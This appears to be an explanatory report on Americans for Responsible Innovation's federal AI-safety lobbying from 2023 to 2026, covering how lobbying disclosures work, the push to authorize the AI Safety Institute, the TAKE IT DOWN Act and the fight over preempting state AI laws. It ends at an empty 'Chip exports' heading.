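# Americans for Responsible Innovation's federal lobbying on AI safety, 2023–2025

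## The group's founding and the rules for reporting lobbying

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that lobbies the US federal government on artificial intelligence (AI). Former Representative Brad Carson and the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded it in late 2023. ARI has had registered lobbyists on its staff since March 2024, so federal law requires it to report every quarter how much it spends on lobbying, which employees lobby, and on what subjects. The reports are public but brief, and some of their figures are easy to misread without knowing the filing rules.

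Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives its founding date and its founders' roles in its profile of itself, *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Carson is president and Gastfriend is executive director. Carson had served in Congress, so he had firsthand knowledge of the kind of office ARI would lobby, while Gastfriend had founded a health technology company. Carson's post was part-time, at least at the start. ARI's 2024 tax return, which the data site Siviq republishes, shows him working ten hours a week without pay and Gastfriend working forty hours with a salary. ARI's report for the third quarter of 2024 lists two former Senate aides as lobbyists, but neither Carson nor Gastfriend (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024).

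Americans for Responsible Innovation launched publicly on 6 March 2024. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) set out three areas of work. The first was harm that AI already does, such as algorithmic bias and interference in elections. The second was national security, including export controls and American competitiveness. The third was "emerging risks", meaning threats that have only begun to appear and may develop unpredictably as AI improves. Much of what people call AI safety would fall in this third area. Carson and Gastfriend wanted to protect the public "without stifling the innovation that drives progress", and said that their money came from individuals, not industry. Organisations such as Omidyar Network have since joined the donors.

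ARI is a 501(c)(4) under the US tax code, which means it may lobby freely in pursuit of its purposes, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts from taxable income. Its sister organisation, the Center for Responsible Innovation, is a 501(c)(3). Donors to the Center can usually deduct their gifts, but the law limits how much it may lobby. According to the Center's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy*, ARI lobbies and argues for specific bills, while the Center does policy research and runs educational programmes for policymakers. The two are separate legal entities that may share resources.

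They also share leaders. The Center's 2024 return, again from Siviq, lists Carson as president and Gastfriend as executive director, and reports no employees and no lobbying. The Center spent $954,332 that year, including a single grant of $935,000 to the Aspen Institute, another Washington nonprofit.

### Who has to register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires organisations and firms that lobby the federal government to register and report. Congress amended it in 2007 to make disclosure fuller and more frequent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*. Filings go to the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, whose *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) is the most detailed official account of the rules. The guidance explains how the two officers interpret the statute, but it lacks the force of law, and the US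 Attorney for the District of Columbia is responsible for enforcement. The only change listed in the 2025 revision is to dollar thresholds, so the rest of the guidance can also be used for 2024.

An organisation that lobbies through its own employees (in-house lobbying) must register if it passes two tests, one about people and one about money.

The test about people is whether the organisation has a "lobbyist" at all. Under the LDA a lobbyist is someone who

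- works for the client for pay,
- makes more than one lobbying contact, and
- spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period.

All three conditions must be met. In the guidance's example, one lawyer at a firm makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying but makes no lobbying contacts. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, no matter how much it earns.

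The financial test is a quarterly threshold. In 2024, an organisation with in-house lobbyists was exempt from registering if its lobbying cost no more than $14,000 in the quarter. The figure rose to $16,000 on 1 January 2025, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). For a hired lobbying firm, the threshold rose from $3,000 to $3,500 in income from one client. The Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* confirms the new figures and that the thresholds are adjusted every four years. An organisation must count the lobbying work of all its staff, including those who are not lobbyists. If a trade association's only lobbyist accounts for $8,500 and a colleague who supports her accounts for another $8,500, the total of $17,000 exceeds the threshold.

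A lobbying contact is a spoken or written communication to a "covered official" on a client's behalf about certain subjects. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2018), a factsheet for nonprofits, lists among these subjects the drafting, amending and passing of federal legislation, the making of regulations, executive orders and other government policy, and the running of federal programmes. Its 2025 edition keeps the same headings. Members of Congress and their staff are covered officials. In the executive branch, the term covers only the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the top five levels of appointees, senior military officers and a class of political staff known as Schedule C. A career scientist at NIST, the standards agency that housed the government's AI Safety Institute, would ordinarily not be a covered official,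 so a conversation with one would not be a lobbying contact. A simple request for a meeting also doesn't count as a lobbying contact.

"Lobbying activities" cover the contacts themselves, the planning behind them, coordination with other groups' lobbying, and research that its author intends, at the time of writing, for use in a contact. The time a research assistant spends drafting talking points for the chief executive's meeting with an official therefore counts, but time spent on a general AI policy paper presumably doesn't count just because a lobbyist happens to cite the paper a year later.

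Once an employee meets the definition of a lobbyist, or the organisation hires someone to do work that will meet it, the organisation has 45 days to file a registration (form LD-1). *Lobbying Registration* (2025), which the outside firm Neil Hill Global Strategies filed for ARI, has spaces for the client, the lobbyists, any covered post they held in the previous twenty years, and three-letter issue codes such as SCI for science and technology. The firm wrote only "Regulation of artificial intelligence" under specific issues. The form also has a space for organisations that contribute more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and help to direct it. Donors who only give money are not listed there, so a registration is a poor guide to who funds a group.

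### ARI in 2023 and its first registration

ARI's first tax return covers 1 September to 31 December 2023. The copy republished by Siviq lists revenue of $501,673 and expenses of $23,064, and Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, a profile also based on tax filings, gives the same figures. All but $1,573 of the revenue came from contributions. ARI spent $17,284 on outside services that it classed as management, $4,995 on a website and the rest on office and computing costs. It had no employees, and Gastfriend, its sole director, worked full-time without pay.

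No lobbying report exists for 2023, very likely because ARI had nobody on the payroll and so nobody who could be an in-house lobbyist under the act. The return also has no entry for lobbying fees, a line that ARI did fill in for 2024. To pass the threshold, ARI would have had to spend well over half of its total outlay on lobbying in a single quarter. ARI could still have held talks with Congress that autumn, because an unpaid founder can do a good deal of relationship-building without registering. On the return, ARI described its programme as building relationships with elected officials and other policymakers, and booked $30 of spending to it.

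ARI's registration took effect on 11 March 2024, five days after the launch, according to the client record attached to its later reports. Under the 45-day rule, the group had until 25 April to file the registration form. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* gives the registered subject as the responsible governance of AI and other emerging technologies. The U.S. Senate's database has a separate client record, effective 15 March, for an outside firm working for ARI. A registrant must file a report for the quarter in which its duty to register arises, even if only part of that quarter remains. ARI's reports therefore begin with the first quarter of 2024, though its registration covered only the last three weeks.

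### What the dollar figure means

A registrant must file a report (form LD-2) within 20 days of the end of each quarter, or by the next business day if the 20th day falls on a weekend or holiday. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate cannot grant extensions. The organisation must keep filing until it ends its registration, even for quarters in which it did no lobbying. For those quarters, it ticks a box on the form to say so.

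The cost on the report is a good-faith estimate. An organisation that spent less than $5,000 ticks a box, and one that spent more rounds to the nearest $10,000. A reported $100,000 can therefore mean anything from $95,000 to $105,000, and rounding could put a year's total from four such reports off by up to $20,000 either way. The error is proportionally largest for small sums. In one of the guidance's examples, a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000.

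Filers also have some freedom in how they reach the estimate. An organisation may ask its professional staff to track the share of their time they spend on lobbying, then apply the average to its budget. Or it may report the whole cost of its Washington office, if it lobbies from there. The two methods could give quite different figures for the same amount of lobbying.

On top of this there are three accounting methods, which the filer marks on the form.

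- Method A uses the LDA's own definitions, as above. It leaves out lobbying of state governments and "grassroots" lobbying, which means appeals to the public to contact their representatives.
- Method B is for charities that report lobbying to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and lets them use the figure they calculate for tax purposes.
- Method C does the same for businesses, trade associations and some other tax-exempt bodies, under a different section of the tax code.

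The tax definitions used in methods B and C include state and grassroots lobbying. A filer who chooses either method may not subtract those costs and must use that method for the whole calendar year. ARI marked method A on its report for the third quarter of 2024. The figure in that report is not directly comparable with one from a trade association using method C, because the association's figure may include advertising and state campaigns that ARI's excludes.

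### Why the firms' income should not be added

Many organisations employ in-house lobbyists and also hire outside firms. Each firm files its own quarterly report and lists its fees as income. The organisation's own reported total may already include those fees.

In their guidance, the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate explicitly read the Lobbying Disclosure Act as requiring an organisation to report all its lobbying expenses, including every payment to a lobbying firm, even if the firm also files a report. The organisation must also include the part of any membership dues it pays to another association that the association spends on lobbying. Only the outside firm's report names the firm's lobbyists.

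Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group spends $60,000 in a quarter on its own lobbying staff and pays a firm $40,000.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Group's own staff and overheads | $60,000 |
| Fee to the outside firm | $40,000 |
| Total on the group's report | $100,000 |
| Income on the firm's report | $40,000 |
| Sum of the two reports | $140,000 |

The group spent $100,000, including $40,000 that its lobbying firm also reported. Adding the two reports counts the $40,000 twice and gives $140,000. Subtracting the firm's figure from the group's total leaves an in-house share of $60,000, give or take the rounding on each form. An organisation's total should be higher than the fees its firms report. If it is not, and rounding cannot explain the gap, somebody has probably filed a wrong figure.

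ARI's 2024 tax return, in Siviq's copy, lists $467,500 in fees for outside lobbying. Adding the outside firms' reported income to the spending in ARI's own lobbying reports for that year would count those fees twice and overstate the total by about that amount.

### What the reports leave out

Under method A, an organisation can run a large public campaign and report little of its cost. The guidance gives the example of a company that wants a bypass built and draws up a lobbying plan that includes advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company counts the cost of producing the plan but not the advertising fees. The total also excludes state lobbying, except for time state lobbyists spend on material for use in Washington. If ARI campaigned for a bill in a state legislature, its federal reports would not include the cost.

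The quarterly figure also excludes election spending. Registrants and their lobbyists list certain political contributions, including those of $200 or more to federal candidates, on a separate half-yearly form (LD-203). Political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, report to the Federal Election Commission. ARI has had one since December 2024, when it filed a statement of organization with Gastfriend as treasurer, according to ProPublica's *Americans For Responsible Innovation Ltd. Political Action Committee (Ari Pac)*. ARI PAC (2026) reports its finances to the commission, separately from ARI's lobbying totals.

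A quarterly report lists the issue codes, the specific issues, the lobbyists active on each, and the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted. It has no field for whether the organisation supported or opposed a bill, and it does not name the members or staff the lobbyists met or divide the cost among the issues. For following ARI's work, these are the most important gaps in the reports.

The guidance requires filers to describe the specific issues they lobbied on in enough detail for a member of the public to understand them from the report alone, and to give the number of any bill involved. In practice, the entries can be very general. ARI's entry for the third quarter of 2024 under the computer industry code reads, in full, "Issues related to the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies." That description could cover lobbying for or against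 almost any AI bill then before Congress, so ARI's positions have to be found in its letters, press releases and other public statements.

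## 2024: the first reports and the campaign for the AI Safety Institute

When ARI registered in March 2024, it named two lobbyists, Doug Calidas and Satya Thallam. ProPublica's record of the registration lists their previous government jobs. Calidas had held four jobs in the office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, including chief of staff. He had also been a lawyer for Senator Joe Manchin and an investigator for the Senate Finance Committee. Thallam had been chief economist of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and a senior counselor in the White House budget office.

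At ARI, Calidas led policy development and outreach to policymakers, according to a biography from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group in Washington. Since 2022 he had also been a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, where he studied how politics affects federal support for scientific research. The fellowship was useful preparation for ARI's first campaign, which concerned the funding and legal standing of a federal science agency.

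According to the U.S. Senate database, ARI engaged an outside lobbying firm, Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, on 15 March, four days after ARI's own registration took effect. ProPublica lists six of the firm's lobbyists on the account, with past jobs in both parties' offices. Lisa Kountoupes had managed the White House's relations with the House of Representatives. Patrick Hayes had been chief of staff to Manchin, and David Peluso to Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican. Adam Hechavarria had been legislative director to Senator Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who co-led the Senate bill that ARI wanted passed. It is unknown whether Hechavarria raised the bill with Young's office.

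### The third-quarter report, line by line

Calidas filed ARI's report for July to September on 17 October 2024. In it, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses for the quarter, rounded from a figure between $225,000 and $235,000. ARI calculated the total under method A, so it should include any payments to outside firms that quarter.

Three entries follow, under the codes CPI (computer industry), SCI (science and technology) and BUD (budget and appropriations). Each lists Calidas and Thallam, and gives the House and the Senate as the bodies contacted. ARI therefore reported no lobbying contact with the White House, the Commerce Department or any other part of the executive branch, though its staff could have talked to career scientists at NIST.

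The CPI and SCI entries consist of the same sentence about the "responsible governance" of AI and other emerging technologies. ARI had used that sentence in its registration, and the Kountoupes firm used it in its own. The filings therefore described this part of ARI's lobbying no more specifically in the autumn than in March.

The BUD entry is more informative, listing AI and "the Fiscal Year 2025 Commerce-Justice-State Appropriations bills", which fund NIST and other agencies each year. ("State" comes from an older title. Congress now calls the bill Commerce-Justice-Science, as ARI did in its press releases.) The entry still doesn't show whether ARI wanted more money or less, or for what.

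None of the three entries mentions the AI Safety Institute or gives a bill number. Yet during that quarter, committees in both chambers approved bills to authorize the institute, and ARI was publicly campaigning for its authorization. ARI very probably spent some of the $230,000 lobbying on those bills, but the evidence for this is its public statements, not its lobbying report.

### An institute without a statute

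The AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The news site MeriTalk described its initial mission as researching how to measure AI safety, evaluating the safety of AI models, and developing guidelines for testing and for reducing risks, including ways to detect AI-generated content. The institute could not compel anyone to follow its guidelines because it was part of NIST, which is not a regulator.

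The institute was also easy to abolish. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, and in July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order on AI. ARI asked Congress for an authorization, a law that would have given the institute a firmer legal basis, and for funding, which Congress sets separately in yearly appropriations.

Two bills would have authorized the institute. The Senate bill was the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), led by Young and Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee. According to the newsletter Transformer, it would have formally established the institute, directed it to develop standards and voluntary guidelines, and created testbeds with the national laboratories for evaluating AI models. Cantwell also wanted the testbeds to help discover new materials for manufacturing.

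The House bill was the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), led by California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), the bill would have amended a 2020 law on AI research to set up a center to study and evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The committee's page lists ARI among eleven endorsers, alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

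### ARI's case for money and authorization

ARI first campaigned for funding. On 23 April 2024, six weeks after registering, it and four other groups led a letter to the members of Congress who write the appropriations bills. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), one of the four, reported more than 80 signatories, including the American Civil Liberties Union, Mastercard and Palantir. The signatories asked Congress to meet NIST's $48 million request for AI-related work and warned that recent cuts to the agency's budget could put that work at risk.

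Three months later the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill that let NIST spend up to $47.7 million of its $1.53 billion total on the institute. Gastfriend (2024) wrote in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Inclusion of AI Funding in Senate Appropriations* that the provision came "Following ARI's request". The request did come first, but that is weak evidence of influence, because dozens of organisations had made the same request and NIST itself had asked for almost exactly this amount before any of them. The bill also gave $206 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. This was an increase of $15 million, but less than ARI had wanted.

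ARI campaigned for authorization jointly with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group for technology companies. On 29 July, two days before the Senate Commerce Committee took up S. 4178, the two groups sent a letter to the leaders of the responsible Senate and House committees. More than 45 organisations signed it, according to Gastfriend's press release. Much of the argument was commercial. The signatories wrote that voluntary standards would help in "de-risking adoption of AI technologies", so a government body that developed them would be good for business as well as safety.

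A second letter followed on 21 October, by which time both bills had cleared committee. This one went to the four party leaders in Congress: Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries in the House, Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell in the Senate. ITI and ARI (2024) asked them to

- prioritise a law authorizing the institute's activities before the 118th Congress ended in January,
- reconcile the Senate and House bills into one final text, and
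- provide the resources for an institute focused on research and on testing AI systems before their release.

The list of signatories had grown to 66. Google and Anthropic, both absent in July, had joined Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So had the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Micron and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Groups mainly concerned with the danger from advanced AI, such as the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, also signed. The Future of Life Institute, another such group, had signed in July but not in October.

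Companies that build AI and groups that want to restrain them do not usually ask for the same law, and the text of the letter partly explains why they did here. ITI and ARI argued that other countries were setting up institutes and might "write the rules for this powerful technology" if the United States held back, and that a statute would give NIST certainty about its role. They did not describe any particular harm that AI might do, and they asked for no new duty on any company. A lawmaker or a company could therefore support the bill without accepting any claim about catastrophic risk, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much support ARI would have found for binding rules.

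In *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Americans for Responsible Innovation's press release on the October letter, Carson said that no other AI measure Congress could pass in the rest of 2024 mattered as much as authorizing the institute. He also described it as an easy, bipartisan step.

### The objections

Seven senators, three of them Republicans, sponsored the Senate bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. The committee approved it by voice vote on 31 July 2024. The bill's main opponent was Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican.

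MeriTalk reported two complaints from Cruz. The first was that Biden's order had put NIST in charge of guiding other agencies and industry towards standards "by which to regulate AI". NIST had no regulatory power of its own, so his concern was what its voluntary guidance might lead to once other agencies adopted it. He pointed to NIST's guidance on generative AI, which treated misinformation, environmental damage and the amplification of social biases as risks. His second complaint was that the bill would entrench an institute "run by White House political officials and members of big tech". ARI's list of corporate signatories did little to answer that objection.

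Most of the amendments Cruz offered to weaken the executive order failed, but the committee accepted one directing the president to forbid federal agencies from issuing AI rules or guidance with certain content, such as that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way" (quoted by Transformer). IT Brew (2024) reported that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, wrote that the amendment would wreck both Cantwell's bill and the executive order. A committee spokesperson said Cantwell had accepted it to avoid delay and expected "many opportunities to fix the legislation" later.

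### What became of the bills, the money and the name

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9497 and eight other AI bills in a single session on 11 September, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The Senate bill's supporters then hoped to attach it to legislation that Congress had to pass. They failed to get it into the annual defence bill because a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, pushed back, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Both bills lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

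A third bill that ARI had praised lapsed with them. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Klobuchar, Calidas's former employer, had proposed federal standards for the transparency and accountability of AI tools. When Thune was elected in November 2024 as Senate majority leader for the next Congress, MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Thune Election as Senate Majority Leader* cited the bill as a sign that he would act on AI and quoted Thallam calling him a leader on the issue. The statement praised Thune more than it endorsed the bill's text. The Commerce Committee had approved the bill in July, but it formally reached the full Senate only on 18 December (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, 2024), too late for a vote.

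Congress did not provide the $47.7 million either. It never passed the Senate committee's appropriations bill, and instead funded fiscal 2025 largely by extending the previous year's budget. For fiscal 2026 it gave the institute's successor up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about a fifth of the maximum that ARI had welcomed in 2024.

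President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on returning to office, a danger that supporters of a statute had foreseen. In February 2025 Obernolte promised another attempt at legislation (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). Later that year Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios described the new name as reflecting the administration's turn from AI safety towards rapid growth, with the center now serving as industry's main point of contact on AI testing. The institute survived without a statute, but its name and mission were left to the administration to decide.

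### New attempts in 2026

On 26 February 2026 the four original sponsors of the Future of AI Innovation Act reintroduced it, this time to authorize CAISI. U.S. Congress' *S. 3952* (2026) records its referral to the Commerce Committee, by then chaired by Cruz. In a statement of support published by the Office of Senator Todd Young, the Software & Information Industry Association complained that Britain's equivalent body had ten times the staff and funding. One of the sponsors, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, also included a section on CAISI in a far larger AI bill of her own.

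The House got further when its Science Committee voted 29–0 on 25 June 2026 for Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which would write the center into law and again rename it, this time the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Members added work on standards for AI agents, research into how AI models reach their outputs, and tracking how far AI can do AI research by itself.

The main disagreement was over funding. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, which Obernolte himself called "insufficient", Roll Call reported. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment and left the figure for later negotiation. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money under either version.

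Obernolte was meanwhile working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader package. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the trade in their June draft, which combined a statute for CAISI with a three-year override of state AI laws. In July they introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to have safety frameworks and would provide for independent checks. The bill went well beyond the voluntary testing that ARI had sought in 2024, but ARI still withheld its full support in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

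By September some House Democrats were asking Speaker Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. No bill to authorize the center had become law by early November 2026. By then the technology industry group Chamber of Progress was already looking to the next Congress for AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Any bill still pending when that Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, as the two bills of 2024 did.

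## 2025: deepfakes, state AI laws and chip exports

ARI ran three large campaigns in 2025, on deepfakes, state AI laws and chip exports, but only the first two appear by name in its lobbying reports. According to Legis1, a political data service, ARI has lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act (S. 146), a bill against deepfakes; the budget bill H.R. 1, which contained a ban on enforcing state AI laws; and appropriations for AI. Legis1 lists no chip bill, so the evidence for the chip export campaign comes from ARI's own letters and press releases.

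Legis1's list may be incomplete, and the article containing it has at least one error. It describes two lobbyists at Neil Hill Global Strategies, an outside firm working for ARI, as having no congressional experience. The firm's registration shows that both had worked for Senator Cantwell and the Senate Commerce Committee.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated deepfakes. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of notice. Its Senate sponsors were Ted Cruz, who had opposed ARI's favoured bill in 2024, and Amy Klobuchar, who had previously employed ARI's lobbyist Doug Calidas. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

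Etienne's *President Signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act* reports that ARI brought together more than 30 groups in support of the bill, including anti-trafficking and children's organisations. Critics feared that platforms would delete lawful speech to avoid penalties, and ARI organised a memo by legal scholars on whether the bill was constitutional. ARI's *Advocacy with an Impact* says the group also gathered thousands of voters' signatures and arranged hundreds of calls to House offices. Federal lobbying reports exclude the cost of such appeals to the public.

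The campaign probably did not decide the outcome. The Senate had already passed the bill without objection in December 2024, in the previous Congress, and the House vote in April 2025 was 409 to 2. ARI calls the act the country's most significant federal AI safety law, but there were few others. It was still the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills. The act is also narrow for a safety law, since it places no duty on the companies that develop AI models.

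### The ten-year moratorium

Three days after the signing, the House passed H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It was mainly a tax and spending bill, but one provision would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Because the bill covered everything from income tax to Medicaid, a lobbying report that lists only "H.R. 1" doesn't identify which provision the lobbying concerned. ARI's public statements show that its concern was the AI provision, which it opposed.

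The House text covered any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt, general laws that also applied to AI, and provisions imposing criminal liability.

The provision then faced a procedural problem in the Senate. H.R. 1 was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Byrd Rule lets senators object to provisions in such bills that have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one, and overriding a valid objection takes 60 votes. A plain ban on enforcing state laws was vulnerable to such an objection because it neither raised nor spent money.

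On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, released a version designed to get round this. States that regulated AI would lose access to money from the federal Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment fund. The committee also removed the exception for criminal liability. Later that month the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd Rule, allowed a version tied to broadband money to stay in the bill.

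#### ARI's study of the state laws at risk

A day after the Senate text appeared, ARI published a study of the two versions, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025). It compared 16 state laws from five policy areas with the wording of the proposals and judged how likely the proposals were to void each law.

| Policy area | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | 2 | 1 | 0 |
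| Government use of AI | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Children's online safety | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Transparency and accountability | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harms from generative AI | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The six laws most at risk explicitly regulated AI. Colorado's AI Act, for example, requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The two safest laws governed how state agencies in California and New Hampshire use AI. Haykel thought this use had no clear connection with interstate commerce.

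The definitions put many of the remaining laws at risk. An "automated decision system" included any computational process that issued a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". A social media feed could fit that description, so Haykel rated New York's law against addictive feeds for children as possibly void, while noting that it did not appear to be an intended target. The risk to Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from AI imitation, depended on whether a court looked only at the new AI provisions or at the older property law that they amended.

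These are one analyst's readings of examples that ARI chose, so the totals do not show what share of all state AI laws was in danger. ARI's publicity also made stronger claims than the study. In the press release *Broad Range of AI Laws Preempted Under Federal AI Law Ban*, Carson predicted "a nationwide freeze on a range of children's online safety measures", although Haykel had rated all three of the children's laws only as "possible". The release's list of areas at medium-to-high risk also omitted government use of AI, where Haykel had found the least danger.

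#### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argued that a company serving the whole country should not have to follow 50 sets of AI rules. Large firms can pay lawyers to track them all, but startups may not be able to. Conflicting definitions could also leave businesses and consumers unsure what the law requires, and compliance costs could slow American firms competing with foreign ones. The worry about conflicting state rules had some basis, since 38 states enacted AI laws in 2025 alone, according to Legis1.

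ARI accepted much of this. Haykel wrote that preemption "is not necessarily harmful" and could support innovation. But ARI objected that the moratorium would remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones. For ten years, it would have blocked proposals such as New York's RAISE Act, which was aimed at the most advanced AI models, with no guarantee that Congress would act in the meantime. In July 2025 ARI posted on Bluesky that preemption could work only if Congress first passed "meaningful guardrails". ARI and supporters therefore disagreed mostly about what a federal law must contain before it may displace state laws.

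#### Who defeated it?

In early June ARI publicised a letter in which 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, opposed the moratorium. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, ARI co-organised the letter, and the signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. ARI also collected more than 25,000 signatures from the public, and on 26 June it held an online press conference with Republican state lawmakers. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

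Americans for Responsible Innovation later wrote that the moratorium "likely would have passed" if ARI and other groups had not fought it. The lopsided vote to remove it does not refute this, because even Cruz voted for removal once the moratorium was clearly lost. The House had already passed the moratorium, the parliamentarian had let a version through, and Republicans had enough votes to pass the whole bill without Democrats. Days before the vote, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and for laws like the ELVIS Act. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in moving to strike the provision.

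Much of the opposition, however, came from people who did not need ARI to give them reasons to object. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium in May, before ARI's study and the legislators' letter. So did Blackburn, whose state had passed the ELVIS Act. Republican governors, the Heritage Foundation and other conservative groups also opposed it, according to Tech Oversight's *Trump 💘 Big Tech, 📈 Big Tech’s Lobbying Blitz*. Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* credits civil society groups and "key lawmakers" with defeating the moratorium, which large technology companies had lobbied for.

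The moratorium would quite plausibly have passed if nobody had organised against it, but there is much less reason to think it would have passed if only ARI had been absent. ARI's most useful contribution may have been bringing in Republican state legislators, because the votes in doubt belonged to Republican senators, who could more easily dismiss complaints from Democrats or a Washington advocacy group. No public record shows that the letter changed a senator's mind.

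The defeat left states free to pass AI safety laws. California enacted a law on the safety of advanced AI models in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December.

### Preemption after the vote

In September 2025 Cruz said the moratorium was "not at all dead", according to a Politico headline cited in Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. In November Trump called for a single federal standard, writing that without one China would "easily catch us in the AI race". He told Congress to put it in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), or pass it separately. Republican leaders persuaded him to hold back a draft executive order while they looked for a bill that could carry the measure, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

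The compromise NDAA text, released on 7 December, had no preemption provision. ARI celebrated and emphasised that opposition to preemption extended beyond Trump's own party. It had hired Neil Hill Global Strategies on 19 November, during the preemption debate. The firm's two lobbyists had both worked for Cantwell, who had helped lead the effort to strike the moratorium in July. Their registration does not mention preemption, so the timing at most suggests a connection.

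Trump signed the executive order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered burdensome and to use some broadband funds as leverage. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or get Congress to pass a statute.

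Obernolte and Trahan tried to write the statute in their June 2026 draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange. Large developers would have had to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and the leading laboratories would have faced audits twice a year.

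The draft was also narrower. If courts read "development" literally, most of the laws in Haykel's study would probably survive, because they regulate how people use AI. California's law on disclosing training data would be at greater risk. Opponents expected a wider effect. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a different objection from a safety group, which complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

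By September 2026, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would override state AI laws but also put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. These federal powers went far beyond anything offered in 2025. Congress had still not passed a preemption law by mid-September, and McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, expected that agreement might take some time even though lawmakers were more willing to regulate.

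### Chip exports

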